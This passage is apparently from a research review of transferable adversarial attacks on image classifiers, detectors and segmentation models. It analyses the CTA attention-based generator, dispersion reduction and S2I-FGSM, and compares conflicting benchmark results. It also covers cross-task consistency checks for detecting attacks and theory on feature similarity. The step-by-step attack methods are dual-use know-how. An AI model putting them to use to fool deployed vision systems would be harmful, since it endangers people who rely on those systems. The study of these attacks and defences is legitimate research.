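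CTA trains a perturbation generator on images from the PASCAL VOC training set. It needs no labels, but it does need a model for each task. Zeng and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier, the detector SSD and the segmentation model U-Net. For each training image, the attack does the following:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap of the clean image with each of the three models.
2. Average the heatmaps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the "co-attention" map.
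3. Subtract every value from 1, which gives the "anti-attention" map.
4. Let the generator alter the image, and clip the result to the budget.
5. Run a ResNet-50 with fixed weights on the altered image and compute the heatmap for its top class.
6. Adjust the generator so that this heatmap moves closer to the anti-attention map.

In symbols, with A₁ to A_K as the heatmaps of the K models,

$$C(i,j) = \mathrm{Scale}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(i,j)\right), \qquad \bar{C}(i,j) = 1 - C(i,j)$$

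$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x + G(x)\}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar{C}(i,j) - A_{adv}(i,j)\right)^2$$

where G is the generator, N is the number of pixels, and A_adv is the heatmap of the altered image. Training lowers L. After training, the attacker no longer needs any of the three models.

Zeng and colleagues describe co-attention as the union of the regions that the tasks use, but they average the heatmaps, which can give a low value to a region that only one task uses. Suppose the three heatmaps have the values 0.9, 0 and 0 at some position, and the highest average anywhere in the image is 0.9. The average at that position is 0.3, which becomes 0.33 after rescaling and 0.67 after inversion. The generator therefore learns to move the classifier's heatmap towards a region that one of the tasks relies on. Taking the highest of the three values would fit their description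 better.

Their published heatmap formula also differs from that of Selvaraju and colleagues. It sums over all positions, which would give a single number instead of a map, so the sum is probably a misprint. The formula also uses the class probability p instead of the raw score. With two classes, that multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.9999, so the heatmap of a confident network would be almost blank unless it were rescaled.

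With raw scores, the heatmap of a ResNet has a simple meaning. A ResNet averages each channel of its last feature map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum:

$$y^c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} F_k(i,j)$$

The gradient of this score with respect to any value in channel k is w_k^c / Z, so the heatmap is

$$A^c(i,j) = \max\left(0, \; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c \, F_k(i,j)\right)$$

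Without the maximum, the heatmap's values add up to the class score, apart from the constant b_c, so the heatmap divides the score among the positions in the image. CTA is therefore a feature-level attack on the last convolutional layer, with a target for how much of the top class's score should come from each position.

An attack can meet such a target without causing a wrong answer. If the whole "cow" score for an altered picture of a cow came from the surrounding grass, the loss would be low and the label would still be right. Most labels did change in the experiments, but as a side effect of the objective.

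The detector and the segmentation model only help to set the target map. All the gradients that train the generator pass through ResNet-50, so CTA does not jointly attack the three models by summing their losses.

### Does attention explain poor transfer?

Zeng and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier finding that different models for the same task have similar heatmaps, and add that heatmaps differ between tasks. On this account, an attack on a classifier moves attention away from the region classifiers use but may move it into a region detectors use, in which case the detector still works. Feature-level attacks such as dispersion reduction have the same problem because they do not control where attention goes.

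The direct evidence is one figure with three heatmaps of a photograph, from ResNet-50, DeepLabv3 and Faster R-CNN. The three look different, but the claim is that heatmaps differ more between tasks than between models for one task. Testing that would take many images and several models per task. The heatmaps also depend on which score is used. Zeng and colleagues define y^c only for a classifier, but a detector has a score for every box and a segmentation model has one for every pixel. A heatmap for one box would probably look different from a heatmap for all the pixels of a class, even if both outputs came from the same backbone.

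The explanation implies that perturbations should transfer well within a task, because models with the same task would share attention, and shared attention would give good transfer. The tests by Chen and colleagues are evidence against this. Perturbations transferred between backbones of the same type but different depth, but they transferred less well between two versions of Faster R-CNN with different types of backbone, and between two such versions of RetinaNet.

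A model can also misclassify an image without any movement in the heatmap for the correct class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. This is a single illustrated case, and the attacker had the network's weights, but it shows that the usual comparison of heatmaps before and after an attack can mislead. If each heatmap is drawn for the top class, the first shows the support for "boxer" and the second shows the support for "airliner", so some of the apparent shift in attention comes from the change of label.

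Attacks with no heatmap in their objective also produce such shifts. In *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a classifier's loss and displayed ResNet-152's heatmaps, which moved from the main object to other regions. A shift in the heatmap therefore doesn't prove that an attack works by directing attention.

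The results of Zeng and colleagues are also evidence that a lack of direction is not the main cause of poor transfer. The two loss-based attacks in their comparison do not control attention either, yet both did more damage than dispersion reduction to every model tested. At a budget of 10, the stronger of the two nearly matched CTA on two of the four detection and segmentation models.

They report no ablation that isolates the role of attention. A good one would train the same generator on the same images with three objectives: the inverted three-task map, the inverted map of the classifier alone, and an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Giving each image the inverted map of another image would test whether the target location matters. Without such tests, CTA's results could come from other advantages. Its training images and its detection and segmentation test images all come from VOC. It is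 also a trained generator, while the competing attacks optimise each image separately. In tests by Nakka and Salzmann, generators trained on ImageNet with only a classifier's loss removed 77% of a detector's score.

### The loss-based rivals

The comparison includes a newer loss-based attack, S2I-FGSM, by Long and colleagues. They start from the observation that classifiers tend to use similar regions of an image but different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. At each step, the attack makes random variants of the image:

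$$T(x) = D^{-1}\left(D(x + \xi) \odot M\right)$$

D is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, and D⁻¹ reverses it. The attack adds random noise ξ to the image, multiplies the strength of each wave by its own random factor M between 0.5 and 1.5, and converts the result back into an image. It then averages the gradients from 20 such variants, each of which acts a little like a different surrogate, and takes an I-FGSM step.

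With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, S2I-FGSM fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 58.9% of images, compared with 47.2% for momentum and 38.2% for random input transformations without momentum. Applying the same random changes directly to the pixels worked less well.

Zeng and colleagues also ran an attack (the "combined attack" below) that combines S2I-FGSM with translation averaging, momentum, random input transformations and SI, which averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled pixel values. They call it S2I-SI-TI-DIM in the text but S2I-SI-TI-FGSM in the tables, so it may not have included momentum and the random transformations.

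### Results at a budget of 16

The classifiers, VGG-19 and Inception-ResNet-v2, were tested on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the other models were tested on the whole VOC 2012 validation set. The table gives accuracy for classifiers, mAP for detectors and mIoU for segmentation models.

| Attack | VGG-19 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.8 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
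| Gaussian noise | 65.7 | 72.1 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| Dispersion reduction | 46.2 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| S2I-FGSM | 0.7 | 0.6 | 33.1 | 26.7 | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| Combined attack | 0.7 | 0.5 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| CTA | 7.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 32.1 | 22.7 |

Unlike most of the earlier studies, this one includes clean scores and a noise control. Noise alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 13%. Dispersion reduction lowered it by 40%, the combined attack by 63% and CTA by 68%. On the four detection and segmentation models, dispersion reduction did 3.1 to 3.8 times as much damage as noise. Perturbation strength alone therefore does not explain most of its effect, although noise with a coarser pattern might have done more damage.

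CTA had the lowest score on all four of these models, but its lead depended on the budget. At a budget of 16, it beat the combined attack by 2.4 to 7.6 points. At 10, it was ahead by 6.6 points on YOLOv3 and 3.2 on FCN, but only 0.3 on Faster R-CNN and 0.5 on DeepLabv3. Its lead also varied by class. At a budget of 16, CTA did the most damage on 14 of 20 object classes with Faster R-CNN and 15 of 21 with DeepLabv3.

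DeepLabv3 still labelled 77.8% of pixels correctly under CTA, and FCN 78.4%, although their mIoU had fallen by more than half. This would happen if the models mistook many objects for background, which covers most of the area in VOC images.

The classification columns are hard to believe as measurements of transfer. S2I-FGSM left Inception-ResNet-v2 with an accuracy of 0.6%. In Long and colleagues' original tests, with the same budget and one other classifier as the surrogate, it fooled that network on only 57% to 59% of images. It reached 98.3% when Inception-ResNet-v2 was its own surrogate. The rerun may have given the loss-based attacks access to the classifiers they were meant to fool, and Zeng and colleagues do call their results an upper bound for classification. Such access cannot explain CTA's 0.5% on the same network, because CTA's generator learned only from ResNet-50 and the two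 other training models. CTA also did much better there than on VGG-19, which is odd because VGG networks are usually easier targets.

### Adversarially trained models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on three models trained partly on adversarial images, again with a budget of 16.

| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 (accuracy) | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | FCN (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 45.9 | 59.7 |
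| Gaussian noise | 75.1 | 40.8 | 56.5 |
| Dispersion reduction | 69.1 | 34.0 | 52.1 |
| S2I-FGSM | 1.0 | 27.9 | 45.5 |
| Combined attack | 0.9 | 25.5 | 43.2 |
| CTA | 0.9 | 19.4 | 24.1 |

These are CTA's best results relative to its rivals. Adversarial training reduced the combined attack's relative damage to FCN from 58% to 28%, but reduced CTA's only from 68% to 60%. This is possibly because the training images contained perturbations from gradient attacks, which may resemble S2I-FGSM's perturbations more than a generator's patterns. If so, training on CTA's own images might protect the model much better.

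At a budget of 10, dispersion reduction was slightly less effective than noise against the adversarially trained FCN, leaving it at 58.7 mIoU compared with 57.9 for noise.

The classification column has the same problem as before. S2I-FGSM left the defended classifier at 1.0% accuracy. Even the strongest version Long and colleagues tested, computed on four classifiers at once, failed on 4.8% of images against another adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

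### Why the two comparisons disagree

In the original tests by Lu and colleagues, dispersion reduction beat every loss-based attack on average. In the rerun, it lost to both loss-based attacks on every model. The original ranking also held in Lu and colleagues' ImageNet test, where every model's clean score is 100 by definition. Dispersion reduction left the detectors at 7.4 on average, while the best baseline with equal steps left them at 9.5. For segmentation models, the figures were 16.9 and 19.3.

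Both papers tested four models with the same names on VOC images at a budget of 16. The original ranges in the next table cover three surrogates. TI-DIM, the strongest baseline on detectors, runs for its usual 20 steps.

| Target | Dispersion reduction, original | Dispersion reduction, rerun | TI-DIM, original | Combined attack, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 38.2–45.1 | 38.0 | 41.4–50.2 | 27.1 |
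| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 2.8–14.3 | 30.9 | 7.5–20.4 | 18.9 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 21.8–29.2 | 59.1 | 31.1–37.0 | 38.1 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 14.4–20.9 | 50.0 | 23.0–27.7 | 29.5 |

Both the order of the attacks and the weakness of dispersion reduction need explaining. The scores on YOLOv3 nearly agree, but on the other three models dispersion reduction left at least twice the highest score in the original tests. The loss-based attacks don't show a gap of this size. The combined attack did about as well as TI-DIM had done on those three models, although a newer attack should have done better.

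The set-ups differ in many ways:

| | Lu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for dispersion reduction | VGG-16, Inception v3 or ResNet-152 | Not named |
| Steps for dispersion reduction | 100 of size 4 | "Default settings" |
| Loss-based rivals | PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM, TI-DIM | S2I-FGSM and the combined attack |
| Steps for the rivals | 20 of size 1 or 1.6, and 100 of size 4 | Default settings, which are 10 of size 1.6 |
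| Data behind the targets' weights | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
| Backbones of the targets | Named | Not named |
| VOC test images | 1,000 | Whole validation set |
| Clean scores and noise control | Neither | Both |

Stronger competing attacks could account for much of the change in ranking. Dispersion reduction originally led the best baseline by only 13% to 14% at equal settings, and S2I-SI-TI-DIM is a much stronger attack than TI-DIM. In tests by Long and colleagues, S2I-SI-TI-DIM images crafted on Inception v3 fooled nine defended classifiers 79.3% of the time on average, compared with 39.0% for TI-DIM. But stronger competing attacks cannot explain why dispersion reduction itself did so much less damage.

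The number of steps does not help explain the order either. More steps had strengthened the loss-based attacks in the original tests, but if the rerun used the defaults, its loss-based attacks took only 10 steps and still performed better. However, they computed more gradients. S2I-FGSM needs 20 per step, or 200 per image, while dispersion reduction needs 100 per image.

The choice among the original three surrogates is not enough to explain the weakness. Even with the worst of them, Faster R-CNN fell to 14.3 mAP and DeepLabv3 to 29.2 mIoU. Zeng and colleagues describe dispersion reduction as an attack that uses VGG features, so VGG-16 is the likely surrogate. If so, the attack was surprisingly weak against VGG-19, which kept an accuracy of 46.2%. In the early tests by Jia and colleagues, VGG-16 perturbations reduced the accuracy of Inception v3, a less closely related model, to 28.7%.

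One possible cause is the implementation. The published algorithm uses the raw gradient with no step size, and following it alone could produce a weaker attack. Another possible cause is image size. Lu and colleagues generated their images at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues do not give a size for theirs.

The targets' weights could also matter. Lu and colleagues used detectors trained on COCO, and segmentation models trained on the part of COCO that has VOC's labels. When they tested on VOC images, they scored only the 20 classes that the two datasets share. Zeng and colleagues used models trained on VOC itself. Those models may be harder to fool on VOC images, but that should also have weakened the loss-based attacks on the same models. The generator's training images also differed, but this affects only CTA's results, not how dispersion reduction ranks against the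 loss-based attacks.

Some of this can be checked because Lu and colleagues and Long and colleagues released their code, and Lu and colleagues also released their test images. Running both attacks from one VGG-16 against two copies of Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, one trained on COCO and one on VOC, would separate the effect of the weights from that of newer competing attacks. Running dispersion reduction with and without the sign step would test the implementation. Zeng and colleagues' paper does not give enough detail to identify the surrogate or the backbones in the rerun, so repeating it exactly would require more information from them.

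### Other comparisons

*Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* comes closest to an independent third test across tasks. It found that dispersion reduction beat the loss-based attacks, which matches the original ranking, but those baselines were weak. For example, the paper's I-FGSM baseline, as published, moves every pixel by the full budget at each step instead of taking small steps. The result is consistent with both earlier comparisons, because dispersion reduction could beat I-FGSM and still lose to S2I-FGSM.

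A test with stronger rivals supports the ranking from the rerun. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the BIA generator in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. They ran every iterative attack for 100 steps of size 4, the settings Lu and colleagues had used for dispersion reduction, with a budget of 10. In one of their comparisons, the target classifiers kept an average accuracy of 83.25% under dispersion reduction and 64.96% under DIM. Zhang also worked on S2I-FGSM, but neither dispersion reduction nor DIM was the group's own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

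However, all of their targets were classifiers. The images and labels varied, covering birds, cars, aircraft, digits and other subjects, but the task was always classification. An attack that uses a classifier's loss may have an advantage against other classifiers that it would not have against a detector. Neither of these comparisons tests dispersion reduction against DIM or S2I-FGSM on a detector or a segmentation model, where the two main papers disagree.

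## Whether different models share the features under attack

The argument for feature-level attacks assumes that models for different tasks compute similar features, and that an image that disrupts the surrogate's features also disrupts the target's. The conflicting scores for dispersion reduction don't show whether either assumption holds, because the two comparisons differ in too many other ways. More useful evidence comes from how well perturbations transfer between different pairs of models, and from how similar the models' features are.

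### Backbone and task in eleven driving models

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published an unusually complete set of transfer results between detection and segmentation. They used six detectors and five instance-segmentation models, all fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100k. They attacked each model on 1,000 images with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 16, then ran all eleven models on every set of altered images.

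For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each lost as a target. PVT, like Swin, is a transformer backbone.

| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, PVT | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99 | 47 | 92 | 57 | 92 | 55 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 39 | 95 | 41 | 38 | 49 | 66 |
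| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 99 | 64 | 100 | 75 | 97 | 65 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 61 | 53 | 64 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (segmentation) | 71 | 35 | 75 | 39 | 100 | 54 |
| Mask2Former, Swin (segmentation) | 18 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 32 | 87 |

Among the ResNet models, changing the task reduced transfer less than changing the backbone. Across all eleven models, perturbations from ResNet detectors removed 93% of the score, on average, from segmentation models with a ResNet of the same depth. Perturbations from those segmentation models removed 75% of the detectors' score. Between two detectors with different types of backbone, perturbations removed only 54%.

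*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) says attacks are difficult to transfer between different detection algorithms because the models may use different features. Here, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are different algorithms, but when both used a ResNet-50 backbone, a perturbation made for either one removed at least 92% of the other's score.

The attack transferred between backbones with different weights. A perturbation from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN cut the score of a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone by 80%. The similar architecture was apparently enough for the attack to transfer, perhaps together with similar training data.

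The two Swin models don't fit the pattern. The Swin detector's perturbation removed 66% of Mask2Former's score, almost the same as the 65% removed by the ResNet-50 RetinaNet's. In the opposite direction, Mask2Former's perturbation did less damage to the Swin detector than Mask R-CNN's did, although Mask R-CNN has a ResNet. One reason may be that PGD worked less well on Mask2Former itself, leaving it with 13% of its score.

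Chen and colleagues had no random-noise control, but they varied the budget for one pair of models. At a budget of 4, the attack on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN cut that model's score by 38% and Mask R-CNN's by 32%. Random noise this faint is unlikely to do so much damage, so most of the transfer is probably real.

The change of task was small, however, since both tasks involve finding and labelling separate objects. The results may not hold for semantic segmentation, which has no boxes.

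### Detecting attacks from disagreement between tasks

Chen and colleagues also used these models to build a detector of attacks. It runs an object detector and an instance-segmentation model on the same image and checks whether they agree. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5. The consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det} + C_{seg}}$$

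where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match, and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation model. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The system flags an image as attacked when its score falls below a threshold.

Across all 30 pairs tested, each a detector and a segmentation model, the area under the ROC curve was above 85%, and it reached 99.9% for the best pair. This area is the chance that a random clean image gets a higher score than a random attacked one.

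The best pairs had similar backbones, and perturbations also transferred best between them. When an attack on one model barely affects the other, their outputs may still partly match. If it damages both, they tend to make different mistakes. For example, the attack on Faster R-CNN caused that model to falsely detect far more riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did under the same attack.

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to make the mistakes agree. Chen and colleagues tested this on a RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50:

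| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both, with the losses added up | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack ruined both outputs and raised their agreement, but not to the level of clean images. Even with a very heavy weight on agreement, the area under the curve was still 95%.

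Feature-level attacks don't control what a head outputs, so they would probably cause disagreement too, though Chen and colleagues tested only attacks that use the models' losses. Dispersion reduction may be an exception. Lu and colleagues saw objects vanish under it, and if neither model detects any objects, there is no disagreement to measure. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the outcome would depend on how the defender handles empty outputs.

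### A much weaker effect in satellite images

A shared backbone helped much less in another study from August 2026, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* by Yu, Xu and Ghamisi. They studied models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and label what has changed, for example from cropland to buildings. They ran ten steps of PGD on both images with a budget of 2 and averaged the results over four datasets. The table gives the percentage by which each target's F-score fell. This score counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model detects the change and names the right type of land.

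| Perturbation from (encoder) | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 (U-Net type) | 85.36 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| EGMSNet (ResNet-34) | 1.05 | 89.62 | 2.72 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.35 |
| BGSNet (PVTv2-B2) | 0.59 | 1.94 | 89.20 | 12.76 | 3.55 | 3.05 |
| CPGNet (PVTv2-B2) | 0.87 | 3.42 | 26.59 | 89.59 | 7.29 | 6.18 |
| ChangeMamba (VSSM-Base) | 0.76 | 2.92 | 4.72 | 5.82 | 89.69 | 10.34 |
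| FoBa (VSSM-Small) | 0.84 | 2.76 | 4.50 | 5.07 | 11.54 | 85.20 |

The attacks cut the targeted model's score by 88.11% on average, but the other models' scores by only 4.43%. The largest transfer, 26.59%, was from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same encoder. The next three largest were from BGSNet to CPGNet and in both directions between ChangeMamba and FoBa, whose encoders come from the same family.

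Most of the other transferred effects are tiny. Randomly shifting the images by up to one pixel lowered EGMSNet's score by 3.16%, a larger drop than four of the five transferred attacks caused. Gaussian noise lowered no model's score by more than 0.05%, but it was weaker than the attacks, with a typical change of half a level.

Even in the pair with the best transfer, CPGNet's perturbation did only 30% as much damage to BGSNet as BGSNet's own did. At the same budget of 2, the perturbation that Chen and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN cut that model's score by 16% and Mask R-CNN's by 14%, so almost all of the damage transferred. The parts after the encoder may explain the difference. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN have similar designs throughout, while BGSNet and CPGNet combine their two images in different ways. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the encoders compute similar features,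 and they describe the link between transfer and shared encoders only as an association.

All six models perform the same task, so a change of task cannot explain the weak transfer. Other work has also found weak transfer within a task. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) found that perturbations rarely transferred between segmentation models, possibly because each model captures spatial context differently. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, VGG-16 assigned the original label to an image that had been altered to make a ResNet-50 output a chosen wrong label.

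Chen et al. and Yu et al. both used loss-based attacks, so their results are direct evidence about architecture but only indirect evidence about feature-level attacks.

### Grouping classifiers by transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, provide a link between the two kinds of attack. They turned transfer into a measure of how similar two classifiers are:

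$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; 100 \cdot \frac{r_{A \to B} + r_{B \to A}}{2}\right\}$$

Here r_{A→B} is the share of images that B misclassifies under a perturbation computed on A, counting only images that both models classify correctly when clean. The small constant ε_s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The measure was applied to 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy, using PGD with a budget of 8.

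Of 13 design features, the basic type of architecture (convolutional network, transformer or MLP-Mixer) best predicted how well perturbations transferred. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as basic components such as normalisation and activation functions. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 fell into the same cluster, which fits the results on driving images. Swin-T fell into another with ConvNeXt-T, which is a convolutional network but, like Swin-T, cuts the input image into four-by-four patches.

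The clusters may also help explain why YOLOv3 resisted dispersion reduction better than the ResNet-50 detectors, since a variant of its DarkNet-53 backbone fell into a different cluster from ResNet-50. This can only be part of the reason, because perturbations from VGG-16 also harmed YOLOv3 less than they harmed the ResNet-50 detectors.

Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement with other attacks, including the feature-level generator BIA, and report that the scores correlated highly with those from PGD. This suggests that, among classifiers, feature-level and loss-based attacks transfer between roughly the same pairs of models.

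The measure is computed from transfer, so it can't explain transfer. It also depends on the attack's strength. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, older attacks did worse on transformers than on convolutional networks, but OPS worked well on both. Different architectures therefore share weaknesses that a weak attack may miss.

### Two networks with the same outputs and different features

Two models can behave identically and still have very different features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to argue that attacks on pixels can transfer while attacks on features usually can't. They consider a network that computes H features φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w. A second network transforms the features with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

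$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = \tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x), \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

The two transformations cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every image:

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

This includes altered images, so any change to the pixels harms both networks equally.

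Suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the features. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which usually differ. For example, suppose the first network has two features and uses only the first. The second network stores the same two features in the opposite order and uses only its second. Adding 1 to each network's first feature changes the first network's output but not the second's.

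Gupta and colleagues then calculate how much of the harm carries over when Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection:

1. If δ may have a length of at most ε, the strongest attack on the first network points along w, so δ = εw/‖w‖. It changes the output by ε‖w‖.
2. The same δ changes the second network's output by ε w · (Qw)/‖w‖.
3. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio

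$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy.

4. Because the rotation is random, Qw points in a random direction. R is therefore distributed like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions.
5. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average of R is 0.
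6. For large H, R is close to a normal distribution, and its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 512 features, the second network's output typically changes by about 3.5% as much as the first's, and half the time the change helps the second network. The chance that the second network's output changes by more than 20% as much as the first's, in either direction, is below 1 in 10,000.

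### Ten ResNets with different random seeds

Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks output one chosen wrong class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the features at one of four layers. They computed perturbations on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested them on others.

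Pixel perturbations worked as well, or almost as well, on networks whose gradients were not used to compute them. Feature perturbations worked on the networks used to compute them but hardly ever on others. Using more networks or a larger budget didn't help. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' features were still similar there.

The pixel budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest would be about 64 levels out of 255, four times the usual maximum. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well pixel attacks transfer at a budget of 8 or 16 levels.

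### What the theorem implies for feature-level attacks

Attacks such as NRDM and dispersion reduction are called feature-level because they optimise an objective computed on a network's features, but they change only the image's pixels. Under Gupta and colleagues' distinction, they are among the attacks that can transfer. The target computes its own features from the altered image, so the attacker does not need to insert one network's features into another.

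NRDM is especially well suited to networks whose features differ by a rotation. A rotation does not change distances, so

$$\|\tilde{\phi}(x') - \tilde{\phi}(x)\| = \|Q^{-1}(\phi(x') - \phi(x))\| = \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

An image that moves the surrogate's features far from their clean values moves the target's features exactly as far. NRDM would compute the same perturbation on both networks if it started from the same random noise. The cosine-similarity objective of Jeong and colleagues has the same property.

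Dispersion reduction does not have it. The standard deviation of N features F depends on their total length and their mean F̄:

$$g(F)^2 = \frac{\|F\|^2 - N\bar{F}^2}{N-1}$$

A rotation keeps the length of a feature vector but usually changes its mean. For example, the features (1, 1) are flat, with a standard deviation of 0, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), with a standard deviation of 1. An image that flattens the surrogate's features may therefore leave the target's features uneven. FDA also depends on the individual features, because it separates strong activations from weak ones.

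Dispersion reduction can still succeed despite the rotation. If the two networks give the same output for every image, any altered image harms both equally, whether or not the target's features are flat. But the rotation would make dispersion reduction compute a different perturbation on each network, so its objective depends partly on how a network happens to arrange its features.

Real networks also limit such rotations. The common ReLU activation sets negative values to zero one feature at a time, so rotating the features before it would usually change what the network computes. Reordering the features would not change the computation, their distances or their standard deviation. Separately trained networks may therefore differ in ways that harm dispersion reduction less than a random rotation would.

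A bigger problem for every pixel attack is that real networks may agree on photographs but not on perturbed images. Suppose each image has two values, and the second is always 0 in photographs. One network outputs the first value, and the other outputs the first value plus ten times the second. They agree on every photograph. But an attack on the first network changes only the first value, so it does one-eleventh as much damage to the second network as an attack designed for that network.

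Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, describe more precisely what has to match. They measure how much damage a perturbation from one model does to another, relative to the second model's own worst perturbation, and whether the two outputs move in related directions. They prove that general versions of these two measures together determine

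$$\min_{g} \; \|\nabla f_S - \nabla (g \circ f_T)\|$$

where f_S and f_T are the two models and g is a linear map plus a constant, much like a simple head. The distance is small when such a head can make one model respond to pixel changes as the other does. Because g can change the number of outputs, the models may perform different tasks.

They also show that this distance is approximately the distance between the models' outputs, but over a somewhat shifted set of images. This supports the idea that reusable backbones share weaknesses, since engineers reuse a backbone because a new head can work with its features. In experiments, they found a positive correlation between the two kinds of transfer. However, the proof assumes perturbations so small that the models are nearly linear, and this assumption may not hold at a budget of 16. The proof also covers the models' outputs rather than the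 middle layers that feature-level attacks disrupt.

### Measuring how similar features are

The usual measure of feature similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It runs two networks on the same images and makes a table for each one, showing how similar the network's features are for every pair of images. It then compares the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LL)}}$$

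Here K and L are the two tables, usually computed after subtracting each feature's mean, and Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. A score of 1 means the tables are the same up to scale. CKA works even when the networks have different numbers of features, which makes it convenient for comparing different backbones.

*Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) notes that the common linear version of CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. It therefore suits NRDM, whose objective also ignores rotations, but it fits dispersion reduction less well. Because it ignores rotations, models can score high on CKA even when their features point in different directions, as Gupta and colleagues found in language models. Some pairs of independently trained models had CKA scores as high as 0.99, yet the average cosine similarity between their features was below 0.05, and perturbations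 of their internal features mostly failed to transfer. Among 13 fine-tuned versions of a single model, both measures were above 0.9, and the perturbations did transfer.

A CKA score also depends on the images used to compute it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) points out that the similarity between two models can vary between datasets, so a score from ImageNet may not hold for street scenes. Researchers normally compute CKA on clean images, so it can miss the differences that matter for attacks, as in the example with two values per image, where the networks would have a perfect score on photographs.

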